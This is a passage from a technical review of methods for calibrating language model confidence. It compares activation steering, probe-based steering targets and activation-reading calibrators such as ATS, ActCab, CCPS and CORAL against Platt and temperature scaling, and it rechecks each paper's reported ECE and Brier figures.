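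ECE rises again at high strengths, especially for the smaller Qwen model. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the ten components belong to a larger system for estimating confidence, which strong steering disrupts, or that an average direction fits individual questions poorly. A simpler explanation is that strong steering may lower confidence too far, and the published figures allow a rough check. If a model is overconfident at every level, its ECE equals its mean confidence minus its accuracy. Subtracting the uncorrected ECE from Qwen's mean rating therefore gives an accuracy of about 17% on PopQA and 21% on NQOpen. If steering pushed every rating down to 0, ECE would equal accuracy. At a strength of 0.8, Qwen's ECE was 0.170 on PopQA and 0.201 on NQOpen, close to those accuracies, so the model was probably rating nearly every answer close to 0.

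The location of the components makes such a uniform drop plausible. For the 7B model on NQOpen, the ten components are the MLP blocks of the last ten layers, 18 to 27. Steering this close to the output can act much like a fixed bias toward lower numbers, which reduces stated confidence whatever the question.

### Steering against the four calibrators

Zhao and colleagues fitted four calibrators to the unsteered models' stated confidence on half of the questions and used the other half for testing. The accuracies in the table are approximate and come from the same subtraction as above; all other values are ECE.

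| Model and dataset | Accuracy (calculated) | None | Best steering | Mean ablation | Platt | Temperature | Histogram | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | 20% | 0.568 | 0.020 | 0.018 | 0.008 | 0.302 | 0.147 | 0.075 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, NQOpen | 21% | 0.555 | 0.103 | 0.374 | 0.016 | 0.304 | 0.033 | 0.054 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, NQOpen | 29% | 0.507 | 0.088 | 0.245 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.191 | 0.057 |
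| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 59% | 0.176 | 0.074 | 0.166 | 0.026 | 0.021 | 0.232 | 0.078 |

Platt scaling beats the best steering in all four rows, by a wide margin in three. Steering beats temperature scaling in three rows, histogram binning in three and isotonic regression in two.

The wins over temperature scaling are weak evidence for steering, because they come from temperature scaling's inability to lower a rating from above 50 to below 50. If nearly all ratings are above 50, no temperature can bring the ECE below 0.5 minus the accuracy. That minimum is about 0.30 for Llama on PopQA, 0.29 for Qwen on NQOpen and 0.21 for Llama on NQOpen, and the measured values are 0.302, 0.304 and 0.245. The last is a little above its minimum, perhaps because some ratings were already low, so the best temperature wasn't high enough to flatten the rest fully. This limit doesn't matter on MMLU, where Llama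 gets more than half of the questions right, and temperature scaling has the lowest ECE of all the methods there.

Platt scaling avoids this floor with its intercept. Its fitted slope was positive in all 22 combinations of model and task in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), so it corrected the level of stated confidence without changing the order of the answers. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) found that temperature scaling could increase ECE by up to 0.18, while Platt scaling was competitive in every setting. It concludes that calibrators usually don't need to be restricted to one parameter.

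The results for isotonic regression and histogram binning look too poor to be right. With about 7,000 MMLU answers in each half, chance differences between the halves should leave histogram binning with an ECE of roughly 0.02 or less, but the reported value is 0.232, worse than no correction at all. Isotonic regression should also have an ECE well below the reported 0.075 on a dataset as large as PopQA. An implementation error seems more likely than a difference in difficulty between the halves, which would have hurt Platt scaling too. Steering's wins over these two calibrators are therefore probably weak evidence in its favor.

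The design of the comparison also favours steering slightly. The researchers tested the calibrators on unseen questions but chose the steering strength that gave the lowest ECE on the full dataset, which includes the questions they used to build the vectors. With thousands of questions and only a handful of strengths, the bias is probably small. Fixing the strength at 0.6 in advance would have given the same ECE in three rows and 0.087 instead of 0.074 for Llama on MMLU. Platt scaling wins despite this bias, so a stricter test could only widen its lead.

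The comparison also leaves out two of the six combinations of model and dataset, Qwen2.5-3B on PopQA and on MMLU. Steering did worst on these two in absolute terms, with a lowest ECE of about 0.11 on PopQA and 0.19 on MMLU.

The best steering strength varies little, which suggests that steering could be useful where labelled questions are scarce. Someone with no labels could start at a strength of 0.6 and expect much of the overconfidence to disappear, at least on questions like these. A calibrator can't be fitted without labels, although Platt scaling needs only a few.

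### How much information is left in the ratings

A model can reach an ECE of 0.020 by giving every answer the same confidence. Llama gets about 20% of PopQA questions right, so a constant confidence of 0.20 would bring ECE close to zero and give a Brier score of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. At a strength of 0.6, where ECE was lowest, the steered model's Brier score was 0.161, so by this measure its ratings were no more useful than a constant 0.20.

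At a strength of 0.5, the Brier score was 0.146, clearly better than the constant forecast's, so the ratings still contained useful information about which answers were right. Steering at 0.6 probably removed most of that information, but a researcher who picks the strength by ECE would still choose 0.6.

The same comparison is possible in four other cases. The constant forecasts are calculated from the approximate accuracies and do not appear in the paper.

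| Model and dataset | Accuracy (calculated) | Brier score of a constant forecast (calculated) | Brier score at the strength with the lowest ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | 20.0% | 0.160 | 0.161 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, NQOpen | 20.8% | 0.165 | 0.159 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, NQOpen | 28.6% | 0.204 | 0.199 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 58.8% | 0.242 | 0.242 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MMLU | 62.5% | 0.234 | 0.263 |

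Steering beats the constant only on NQOpen, by 0.005 or 0.006, a difference that a one-percentage-point error in the calculated accuracy would be enough to produce. On MMLU, steered Llama ties with the constant and steered Qwen does worse. The improvements over the unsteered models are much larger. On NQOpen, for example, steering cut Qwen's Brier score by 67%, from 0.485 to 0.159. But the unsteered ratings were so far off that replacing them all with a single sensible number would have achieved nearly the same improvement.

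The steered ratings still carry some information about which answers are right. Some of them remain miscalibrated, and a calibrator could remove that error. The calibration part of the Brier score is at least the square of ECE. For Qwen on NQOpen, that is 0.103², or about 0.011, so an ideal calibrator fitted after steering would lower the score to 0.148 or less, compared with 0.165 for the constant.

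It is still unclear whether the steered ratings are more informative than the unsteered ones, and only a gain that survives recalibration counts in favour of combining the two methods. Answering this requires the Brier scores of both sets of ratings after Platt scaling. Zhao and colleagues report only ECE in their comparison with the calibrators, and they did not fit a calibrator to the steered ratings. They call circuit-level intervention a "promising complement" to output recalibration, but their experiments test it only as an alternative.

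### Confidence in its own answer, right or wrong

A further experiment gives reason to doubt that this particular vector improves discrimination. The vector is built from one set of prompts that contains errors and another that contains true answers, which suggests that it captures the difference between being wrong and being right. To check this, Zhao and colleagues also tried replacing Qwen's wrong answers on PopQA with another name for the true answer, a different wrong answer of a plausible type, and an unrelated phrase of the same length.

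| Answer put in place of the model's own | Average change in TSLD | Top ten components in common with the original circuit |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | −8.50 | 10 |
| Another name for the true answer | −8.24 | 9 |
| Plausible wrong answer | −7.71 | 10 |
| Unrelated phrase of the same length | −8.68 | 7 |

Confidence dropped by about the same amount every time. When a plausible wrong answer replaced the model's own, the search still recovered all ten of the original components. The vector therefore mostly captures the difference between an answer the model chose and one it did not. Zhao and colleagues also conclude that the circuit writes confidence in the answer the model has committed to, largely regardless of whether that answer is correct. The higher ratings that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found for answers in the assistant's own turn also support this conclusion.

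In the main experiment, the models rate only answers they chose, so subtracting this vector should lower confidence in right and wrong answers alike. That is enough to correct average overconfidence, and it explains why steering does so well on PopQA and NQOpen, where the models are far too confident nearly everywhere. The effect can still differ between questions because the later layers are nonlinear, but nothing in how the vector was built suggests that it would be larger for wrong answers.

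A comparison with the components that retrieve facts supports this reading. The researchers searched for the components that produce the answer, using the same questions and search method but replacing the TSLD with the logit of the answer. Only three of the top ten components were the same as in the confidence circuit. Zhao and colleagues infer that the model has a real estimate of its uncertainty in the pathway that produces the answer, and that the confidence circuit fails to pass it on. The small overlap is consistent with that inference but doesn't establish that the estimate exists.

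The questions that Zhao and colleagues excluded may be more promising for improving discrimination. On some of them, the model's confidence had risen when the true answer replaced its own. A search on these questions found a circuit made up mostly of attention heads, with none of the original ten components. Zhao and colleagues use this result to show that the first circuit is specific to overconfidence. But components that raise confidence when the right answer appears are also natural candidates for improving discrimination, and Zhao and colleagues did not steer them.

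Another option is to rescale attention heads only when a probe flags a confident answer as probably wrong. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence*. On mathematics problems, it raised the AUROC of Qwen3-4B's stated confidence from 0.665 to 0.903 and lowered its ECE from 0.219 to 0.117.

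## Steering each question towards a target confidence

Zhao and colleagues applied the same steering strength to every question. Suppose a model states 80% confidence on two questions, but its chance of being right is 30% on the first and 90% on the second. Its confidence needs to fall on the first and rise on the second, so the same shift can't correct both. The law and arithmetic questions that shared a score had the same problem. A vector's effect varies between questions, but not necessarily in the way calibration requires.

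Some of the variation comes from the rating scale. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) groups the effects of steering by the model's starting confidence, on a scale from 0 to 9. Steering downwards moved ratings by more than 2 points on average in almost every group. Steering upwards did so only in the lower groups, because ratings that started in the upper half reached the maximum of 9.

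The remedy is to choose the steering strength separately for each question, which requires an estimate of how confident the model should be. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) takes that estimate from the model's activations.

### Separate signals for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar used the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Their questions came from MATH (competition problems), MMLU, TriviaQA (general knowledge) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). They prompted the models for only an answer, only a confidence rating from 0 to 100, or both (the joint prompt). They measured accuracy on a single question as the share of the model's 50 answers that were correct.

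Miao and Ungar then trained two probes with ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large weights. One predicted accuracy from activations under the answer-only prompt, and the other stated confidence from activations under the confidence-only prompt. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probes explained up to 55% of the variance in accuracy and 85% of the variance in stated confidence on test questions. The cosine similarity between their weights was below 0.04 at every layer, so the two directions were nearly perpendicular. They report the same pattern across their models and datasets, and conclude that the activations contain good information about accuracy that the model does not use when it states its confidence.

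The cosine alone is weak evidence for this. Two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions typically have a cosine of only 0.01 or 0.02, and probes with perpendicular weights can still make correlated predictions if their input activations vary together. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) found cosines below 0.16 in Qwen and Llama even between directions that mark correct answers but come from different tests. This also suggests that an accuracy probe trained on one kind of question may not set good targets for another.

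A removal test supports the conclusion better. Miao and Ungar found ten directions for accuracy and ten for stated confidence. When they removed either set, the probe for that quantity could no longer predict it. After they removed the accuracy directions, the stated-confidence probe kept 96% to 99% of its explained variance. After they removed the stated-confidence directions, the accuracy probe kept 72% to 96%. Most of what determines stated confidence therefore seems unrelated to the accuracy signal, at least as far as linear probes can detect.

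Studies of larger models also suggest that a model's confidence can be readable from its activations without being a good signal of accuracy. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reports that in Gemma 3 27B, activations just before the answer explained 39% of the variance in stated confidence and 58% of the variance in the calibrated confidence score, but separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.59. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) removed the part of stated confidence that is shared with calibrated token probabilities. The remainder still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer or abstain, but barely predicted whether the answer was right.

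The relationship between the confidence and accuracy directions also depends on the prompt. When Miao and Ungar computed the directions from differences in means instead of probe weights, the cosine between them was as high as +0.26 under the confidence-only prompt and as low as −0.63 under the joint prompt. They attribute the reversal to interference from reasoning. However, the joint prompt asks for the rating before the solution, so reasoning already written out is unlikely to be the cause. Steering confidence under the joint prompt also reduced accuracy. For these reasons, they steer only in a separate run where the model rates its confidence without solving the problem.

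### From a probe to a steering strength

The method uses one direction to read accuracy and a different one to change the rating. Evidence on two other concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, supports this choice. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between a probe and a plain difference in means. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference in means than the best direction for probing was.

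To build their steering vector, Miao and Ungar used 11 versions of the confidence-only prompt, ranging from one with a note telling the model to assume it is probably wrong to one with no note. For each question, they subtracted the average activation for ratings below 25 from the average for ratings above 75, then averaged these differences over questions. Comparing activations for the same question keeps its topic and difficulty out of the vector. They scaled the vector to the length of an average activation, so a strength of 0.5 adds a vector half that long.

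The first stage sets a target confidence $c_q^*$ for each question $q$. The accuracy probe estimates accuracy from the activation at the end of the prompt, and isotonic regression, fitted on validation questions, calibrates this estimate to give $c_q^*$.

The second stage finds the strength. Miao and Ungar steer the model on validation questions at 41 strengths from −2 to 2 and record the mean stated confidence at each. A smooth, steadily rising curve $g$ through these points gives the mean confidence at any strength. Reading the curve backwards gives the strength for the target:

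$$\alpha_q=g^{-1}(c_q^*)$$

Suppose the probe's estimate for a mathematics problem is 0.42 and isotonic regression lowers it to 0.35. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, mean stated confidence was 29.3% at a steering strength of −0.50 and 37.4% at −0.25. Linear interpolation between these points gives a strength of about −0.32 for a target of 35%. The software steers the model at that strength, collects 50 ratings and reports their mean.

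However, 35% is only the average confidence at this strength. Llama's unsteered average on MATH was 45.3%, so a strength of −0.32 lowers confidence by about 10 points on average. If the model started at 60% on this problem and fell by the same 10 points, it would end at 50%. The method can also move confidence in the wrong direction. A problem with a target of 60% gets a positive strength because 60% is above the average, even if the model originally stated 80%. Using the question's unsteered confidence as a second input to the curve could fix this, but would require more ratings.

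Some targets may also be out of reach. Between strengths of −0.75 and 0.75, Qwen's mean confidence on TruthfulQA rose only from 52.6% to 64.1%. A strength of 2 may widen the range, but it adds a vector twice as long as the activation itself. By contrast, the instruction-tuned Llama's mean confidence jumped from 39.2% to 85.8% between strengths of −0.50 and −0.25, so a small error in the strength would change the rating a lot.

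### Results on MATH

Miao and Ungar compared four sources of confidence on the MATH benchmark. SteerConf, despite its name, changes only the prompt. It has the model rate its confidence under cautious and confident instructions, then combines the ratings.

| Model | ECE, token probability | ECE, unsteered rating | ECE, SteerConf | ECE, steered rating | Squared error, unsteered | Squared error, steered |
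|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.684 | 0.149 | 0.463 | 0.037 | 0.084 | 0.024 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.735 | 0.351 | 0.243 | 0.033 | 0.159 | 0.021 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.750 | 0.360 | 0.195 | 0.107 | 0.167 | 0.035 |

The paper describes the improvement over unsteered ratings as a factor of 4 to 7, but the values in the table give factors of 4.0 for Llama, 10.6 for Mistral and 3.4 for Qwen.

Miao and Ungar call the squared error a Brier score, but it compares a question's mean rating with the share of its 50 solutions that were correct. This leaves out the variation between attempts at the same question, so the values look much lower than the Brier scores in other studies.

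The drop in squared error is large, but the comparison doesn't show how much of it required steering. The steered ratings use a trained probe, a calibrator and a curve, all fitted on extra questions, while the unsteered ratings had no correction. A fair test would also include the unsteered ratings after Platt scaling and, most importantly, the calibrated probe on its own.

### The steered rating or the probe's own number

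Miao and Ungar reverse the usual order of the two methods. They first use a probe to get a calibrated estimate, then steer the model to state it. The information about accuracy comes from the probe, so steering doesn't need to improve the estimate.

There are good reasons to expect some loss in delivery. If a given strength shifts every question's confidence by the same amount, then

$$\text{steered confidence}_q\approx c_q^*+(s_q-\bar s)$$

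where $s_q$ is the model's unsteered confidence on the question and $\bar s$ is the average over all questions. The term in brackets is left over from the original rating. If it is unrelated to the probe's errors, the squared error of the steered ratings equals that of the probe plus the variance of $s_q$. The leftover could help if the original rating contained information about accuracy that the probe had missed. But a logistic regression with both numbers as inputs could use that information without steering, and could give each number a suitable weight.

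The closest measurement comes from a method that uses training instead of steering. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, trained a probe on TriviaQA, replaced the confidence in a model's own responses with the probe's estimates, and fine-tuned a base model on the edited text. The table gives ECE for Qwen3-14B. The last column is the average over three other sets of factual questions. The probe's value in that column is calculated from its separate results.

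| Source of confidence | TriviaQA | Other question sets |
|---|---|---|
| Original stated confidence | 0.178 | 0.542 |
| Probe's own number | 0.015 | 0.056 |
| Stated confidence after training | 0.024 | 0.113 |

Training removed most of the original error, but the probe was still better calibrated than the text the model learned to write from the probe's estimates. On the other question sets, the probe's ECE was about half that of the text. Labelling every response to a question with the probe's average estimate for that question narrowed the gap only slightly, to 0.099. Steering may lose more or less calibration than training does, but these results give no reason to assume that steered text would be better calibrated than the target used to steer it.

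Steering also takes more computation. For 1,000 test questions, Miao and Ungar's method generates 50,000 steered ratings, in addition to the runs that produce the answers. The probe needs only one activation per question and a weighted sum of its coordinates. Both approaches need repeated solutions to train the probe, but steering also needs the curve. Measuring the curve on 200 validation questions would add at least 8,200 ratings, one per question at each of the 41 strengths.

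Averaging also undermines the main reason for steering, because software calculates the mean of the 50 ratings and the model doesn't write it in its reply. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, their mean has a standard error of about 3 points, but a user who saw a single rating would get the full 20 points of noise. An operator who displays a calculated number anyway could display the probe's estimate.

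Access to activations isn't a reason to prefer steering either, since anyone who can steer the model can also read the probe. Xi and colleagues chose training because the model then needs no probe once it is in use. *Uncertainty Distillation* (2025) likewise fine-tunes a model to state its own calibrated uncertainty. Steering, by contrast, would have to be applied in every conversation. Other methods avoid steering by using a probe to adjust the output probabilities directly.

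Steering has a clearer advantage when the confidence must affect what the model does next. Kumaran found that steering Gemma 4 along a direction specific to stated confidence changed the model's later decisions to abstain. A number displayed beside the answer could not do that unless someone fed it back into the prompt. Steering could also make an answer's wording match its confidence, so that "definitely" does not appear next to 35%. Miao and Ungar's method can't do this because it leaves the run that generates the answer unchanged.

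### Adding doubt to the wording

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, steer the answer itself. They had a larger language model score how much doubt each answer expressed, from 0 for a plain assertion to 1 for a refusal. Their steering vector is the difference in mean activations between questions whose answers scored high and questions whose answers scored low. They tested it on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and PopQA.

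The target is semantic uncertainty, which measures how much the meaning of the answer changes when the model answers repeatedly. Ji and colleagues sample ten answers, group those with the same meaning and calculate the entropy over the groups, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If $\mathrm{SU}_q$ is this value and $\mathrm{VU}_q$ is the doubt in the model's wording, the strength is

$$\alpha_q=\min\bigl(\max(\mathrm{SU}_q-\mathrm{VU}_q,\,0),\,\alpha_{\max}\bigr)$$

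If all ten answers have different meanings, $\mathrm{SU}_q$ is 1. With a $\mathrm{VU}_q$ of 0.2, the strength would be 0.8 for Llama-3.1-8B, whose cap is 1, but only 0.4 for Mistral-7B, because its cap is lower. The strength is never negative, so the method can add doubt but cannot remove it from answers that are too hesitant.

The table averages the results over the three datasets. Before steering, all wrong answers counted as confident, since the models rarely hedged without refusing.

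| Model | Confident wrong answers | All wrong answers | Right answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.4% → 22.3% | 32.4% → 25.7% | 48.5% → 46.4% | 19.1% → 27.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.9% → 29.1% | 46.9% → 35.4% | 45.3% → 43.4% | 7.8% → 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1% → 34.6% | 48.1% → 43.1% | 35.7% → 34.9% | 16.2% → 22.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 29.7% → 23.5% | 29.7% → 27.0% | 64.1% → 62.9% | 6.1% → 10.1% |

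The number of confident wrong answers fell by 29.6% on average. For Llama-3.1-8B, about two thirds of the drop came from refusals and the rest from hedging. Refusals disproportionately replaced wrong answers, which made up 40% of the model's original answers but about three quarters of the net number lost to refusals.

Random vectors, used as a control, achieved about three quarters of the real vector's effect for Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA. They lowered the rate of confident wrong answers from 23.3% to 20.1%, while the real vector lowered it to 19.0%. The real vector had a much clearer advantage on NQ-Open (26.2% against 35.2%) and PopQA (21.6% against 28.8%). Replacing the ten sampled answers with a probe's prediction of semantic uncertainty saves computation, but on TriviaQA it lowered the rate only from 23.3% to 22.3%.

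The method also depends on the quality of its target. In one example from Ji and colleagues, the model had to divide a third by a half. It treated "a third" as 3 and repeatedly answered 6 instead of two thirds. Because its answers agreed, semantic uncertainty was zero, so the method would add no doubt. Sadeghi and Becker found a similar limit on PopQA with a fixed vector towards "unknown". The vector raised abstention by 18 to 44 percentage points on wrong answers that the model rarely repeated, but by only 2 to 5 points on those it repeated in at least four of five samples.

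Ji and colleagues judge success by how closely the wording matches semantic uncertainty and by the rates in the table. They do not measure ECE or compare steering with showing a calibrated number beside the answer. Their results therefore establish that adaptive steering can change the wording usefully, but do not establish that it improves on recalibration.

### Setting the strength from predicted error

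Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025), in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, use adaptive strength to correct answers instead of confidence. Their method, Mechanistic Error Reduction with Abstention (MERA), trains a linear probe at each layer to predict the model's error, defined as 1 minus the probability it gives to the right answer. With probe weights $w$, activation $h$ and a threshold $\tau$, the added vector is

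$$v=-\frac{w^\top h-\tau}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w\quad\text{if }w^\top h>\tau,\qquad v=0\text{ otherwise}$$

Steering makes the smallest change that lowers the predicted error to the threshold $\tau$. For example, if $\tau$ is 0.4, steering lowers a predicted error of 0.7 to 0.4 but is not applied when the predicted error is 0.3.

Lowering the probe's prediction need not lower the real error, so MERA checks the effect on a calibration set. It tries ten thresholds and chooses the one with the largest gain in accuracy, provided that the gain exceeds a safety margin. If no threshold passes, MERA leaves the model alone, which is the "abstention" in its name. For $K$ thresholds, $N$ questions and an allowed failure probability $\delta$, the margin is

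$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2N}}=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2\times10/0.01)}{2\times250}}\approx0.12$$

With the 250 calibration questions that Hedström and colleagues used for most tasks, MERA steers only if doing so raises accuracy by more than 12 percentage points. A strict guarantee would require twice this margin, because the formula assumes scores between 0 and 1, but steering can change the score on one question by −1, 0 or 1.

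Hedström and colleagues tested MERA on six models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, using five classification tasks. It sometimes raised accuracy by a large amount, for example from 11% to 89% for the instruction-tuned Qwen-2.5-3B on spam detection. It also made difference-in-means vectors safer to use, usually by not applying them where they would have reduced accuracy.

But much of the gain may come from switching the model to the most common label. A model with 11% accuracy on a two-way task would score 89% by reversing every answer. On the yes/no task, "no" was the right answer to 67.5% of the questions, and all six steered models ended with accuracies between 65% and 70%, after starting between 33% and 64%. Adding a fixed bias to the logit of "no", as vector scaling can, might have worked as well.

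The sentiment classification results are better evidence of a real improvement. The instruction-tuned Qwen's accuracy on that task rose from 7% to 72%, above the 55% it would get by always choosing the most common label. On the two MMLU tasks, whose four answer letters are more evenly balanced, MERA left accuracy unchanged in nine of the twelve combinations of model and task when the answer came from the last prompt token.

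## Methods that read activations and adjust the probabilities

A probe can also correct a model's output probabilities directly, without any steering. The model runs unchanged, and a small trained network reads some of its activations and uses them to adjust the probabilities or to calculate a new confidence. Such methods compute the corrected confidence $c'$ from both the original confidence $c$ and an activation $h$:

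$$c'=g(c,h)$$

Two questions with the same original confidence can then get different corrected values. For example, a probe that detects a question's subject could separate the earlier law questions from the arithmetic questions, which all had a confidence of 0.8.

How much $h$ adds depends on the layer. The last-layer activation contains little information that the full set of logits lacks, because the unembedding matrix maps its few hundred or few thousand coordinates to tens of thousands of logits. But a confidence score reduces those logits to a single number, so even the last-layer activation can add a lot to it. A middle layer may also hold information that later layers discard.

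### A temperature for every token

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, let the temperature depend on the activation. Their method (ATS) adds one extra transformer layer, which reads the last-layer activation $h_t$ before each token and outputs a single number $\tau(h_t)$. The corrected logits are

$$z'_t=e^{\tau(h_t)}z_t$$

This is temperature scaling with $T=e^{-\tau(h_t)}$, so the most likely next token stays the same.

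Xie and colleagues trained the extra layer on a general set of instructions and answers. When the model's top token was right, the loss rewarded giving it a higher probability, and when it was wrong, the loss rewarded spreading the probability evenly over the vocabulary. For Llama-2-7b-Chat on MMLU, ECE was 0.298 without correction, 0.270 with a fixed temperature and 0.125 with ATS.

Much of this advantage came from the loss. When trained with ordinary cross-entropy, which the researchers also used to fit the fixed temperature, ATS lowered ECE only to 0.226. Simplifying the extra network to a linear one made much less difference (ECE 0.140). The comparison doesn't include a fixed temperature fitted with the special loss, which would be needed to isolate what the activations contribute.

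### Predicting whether the answer is right

ActCab replaces token-probability confidence altogether. Liu, Fatahi Bayat and Wang (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Factuality via Activation-Based Confidence Calibration and Guided Decoding*, average the last-layer activations over the $n$ tokens of an answer and pass the result through a linear layer:

$$c'=\sigma\Bigl(w^\top\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}h_t+b\Bigr)$$

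Training such a probe on labels of 1 for right and 0 for wrong can make it overconfident. Liu and colleagues therefore train preliminary probes on part of the data, use them to score the remaining answers, and sort those answers into ten bins by score. They then use the accuracy in each bin as the training target for its answers, which builds a kind of histogram binning into the training.

With Llama-2-7B on five question sets, average ECE was 0.118 for the uncorrected token probabilities, 0.112 after temperature scaling and 0.054 for ActCab. Without the binned targets, ActCab's average was 0.080, so nearly half of its improvement over temperature scaling came from the binning.

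Liu and colleagues also use the probe to choose the words of an answer. Their decoding method, CoDec, scores the seven most likely next tokens by $0.3\,p+0.7\,c'$, where $p$ is the token's probability and $c'$ is the probe's confidence, and picks the highest. Their example asks where the Pilgrims first landed. If the model gives "Plymouth" a probability of 0.6 and "Provincetown" 0.2, and the probe gives them confidences of 0.3 and 0.7, the scores are 0.39 and 0.55, so CoDec picks "Provincetown", which is correct. CoDec keeps its answer only if the probe assigns it higher confidence than the model's usual answer. Liu and colleagues report that CoDec outperformed two methods that edit activations on the harder question sets, including TruthfulQA, and did about as well on the others.

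A later method uses the activations in a different way. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability*, measure how easily a change to the last activation displaces the model's answer. Their method, CCPS, moves the activation in the direction that lowers the probability of the chosen token $t$ fastest. If $w_k$ is the unembedding row of token $k$ and $p_k$ its probability, that direction is

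$$d\propto\sum_k p_kw_k-w_t$$

CCPS moves an activation in one direction in five steps and recalculates the logits at each step. Its measurements include how far the activation has to move before another token becomes the most likely. A classifier uses these measurements to predict whether the model's answer is right. CCPS uses the changed activations only for measurement, so the answer stays the same.

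With only two possible tokens, A and B, the distance to the switch would be

$$\frac{z_A-z_B}{\lVert w_A-w_B\rVert}$$

The denominator is the same for every question, so this distance would carry no more information than the logit gap. Any additional information must come from the other tokens in the vocabulary.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested CCPS on four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, using MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro. Their baselines included temperature scaling and several probes. Compared with the best earlier method, CCPS reduced ECE by about 55% and raised AUROC by 6 percentage points on average. The AUROC result is better evidence that the measurements add information, because a calibrator alone could have lowered ECE.

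### CORAL: predicting the error in each option's probability

ActCab's confidence score and CCPS both assess a finished answer. CORAL, by Miao and colleagues, corrects the probability of every option in a multiple-choice question, so it can also change the answer. Its probe predicts the residual of each option $j$:

$$r_j=y_j-p_j$$

Here $p_j$ is the model's probability for the option, and $y_j$ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. In the Feilden question, where the model gave "architect" 81% and "politician" 11%, the residuals are −0.81 and +0.89. The other two options have residuals of −0.04 each.

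In a calibrated model, the residuals average zero at each level of probability. They are all zero only if the model is always certain and always right, although Miao and colleagues write that this holds for any perfectly calibrated model. If the probe's only input were $p_j$, its best prediction would be the accuracy at that level minus $p_j$, and adding this prediction to $p_j$ would be ordinary recalibration. CORAL can improve on ordinary recalibration only by using information in the activations that $p_j$ lacks.

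CORAL runs the model on the question followed by each option in turn. It averages the activations at a chosen layer over the option's tokens, standardises them and feeds them to the probe, a network with four hidden layers. The probe's training minimises the squared error plus a penalty $\lambda\hat r^2$ on the size of the predicted residual $\hat r$. For a known residual $r$, the minimum is at $\hat r=r/(1+\lambda)$, so the penalty shrinks the corrections.

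The true residuals of a question always sum to zero, because both the $y_j$ and the $p_j$ sum to one. The predictions need not, so CORAL first subtracts their mean. It then adds the centred predictions to the probabilities, sets negative results to zero and rescales:

$$\tilde r_j=\hat r_j-\frac1K\sum_k\hat r_k,\qquad p'_j=\frac{\max(p_j+\gamma\tilde r_j,\,0)}{\sum_k\max(p_k+\gamma\tilde r_k,\,0)}$$

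$K$ is the number of options, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction. A strength of 1 worked best on validation questions. The table shows the correction at this strength for the Feilden question. The four predicted residuals are taken from the paper's illustration of the method, but their assignment to the options is invented.

| Option | Original probability | Predicted residual | Centred | Sum | Corrected probability |
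|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architect | 0.81 | −0.43 | −0.31 | 0.50 | 0.467 |
| Politician | 0.11 | +0.30 | +0.42 | 0.53 | 0.495 |
| Priest | 0.04 | −0.12 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.037 |
| Soldier | 0.04 | −0.23 | −0.11 | −0.07 | 0.000 |

The answer changes to "politician", with a confidence of about 50%. At half the strength, the answer would still be "architect", but its confidence would fall to 65%.

CORAL is closer to output recalibration than to activation steering, although Miao and colleagues call it a steering method and describe $\gamma$ as the size of a shift in the activations. The formula changes only the probabilities, and one could apply it to activations saved from an earlier run. CORAL's results are therefore not evidence about what adding a vector to the activations can do.

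The researchers trained one probe on 8,400 MMLU questions. They trained another on 10,000 questions from RACE, a reading comprehension test, and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, setting aside a fifth for validation. The table compares Mistral-7B with and without CORAL, both with a few solved examples in the prompt (few-shot prompting).

| Test | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
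| MMLU | 61.3% → 64.2% | 0.185 → 0.033 | 0.226 → 0.179 |
| RACE | 61.4% → 74.9% | 0.032 → 0.031 | 0.197 → 0.156 |
| CommonsenseQA | 73.7% → 74.4% | 0.150 → 0.088 | 0.184 → 0.183 |

CORAL mostly improved calibration on MMLU and accuracy on RACE. The other two models, Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-7B, also gained far more accuracy on RACE (13 and 17 percentage points) than on the other tests (0.3 to 3 points). The paper's headline 10% accuracy improvement is relative. The average absolute gain is 5.9 percentage points, and RACE accounts for more than four fifths of it.

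### How much an ordinary calibrator could have done

The February 2026 preprint compares CORAL with few-shot prompting, two other confidence methods and one method that edits activations, but not with temperature scaling or any other output calibrator. Miao and colleagues' ICML 2026 slides don't include such a comparison either. CORAL's lower ECE therefore doesn't show that activations are needed to correct the model's confidence.

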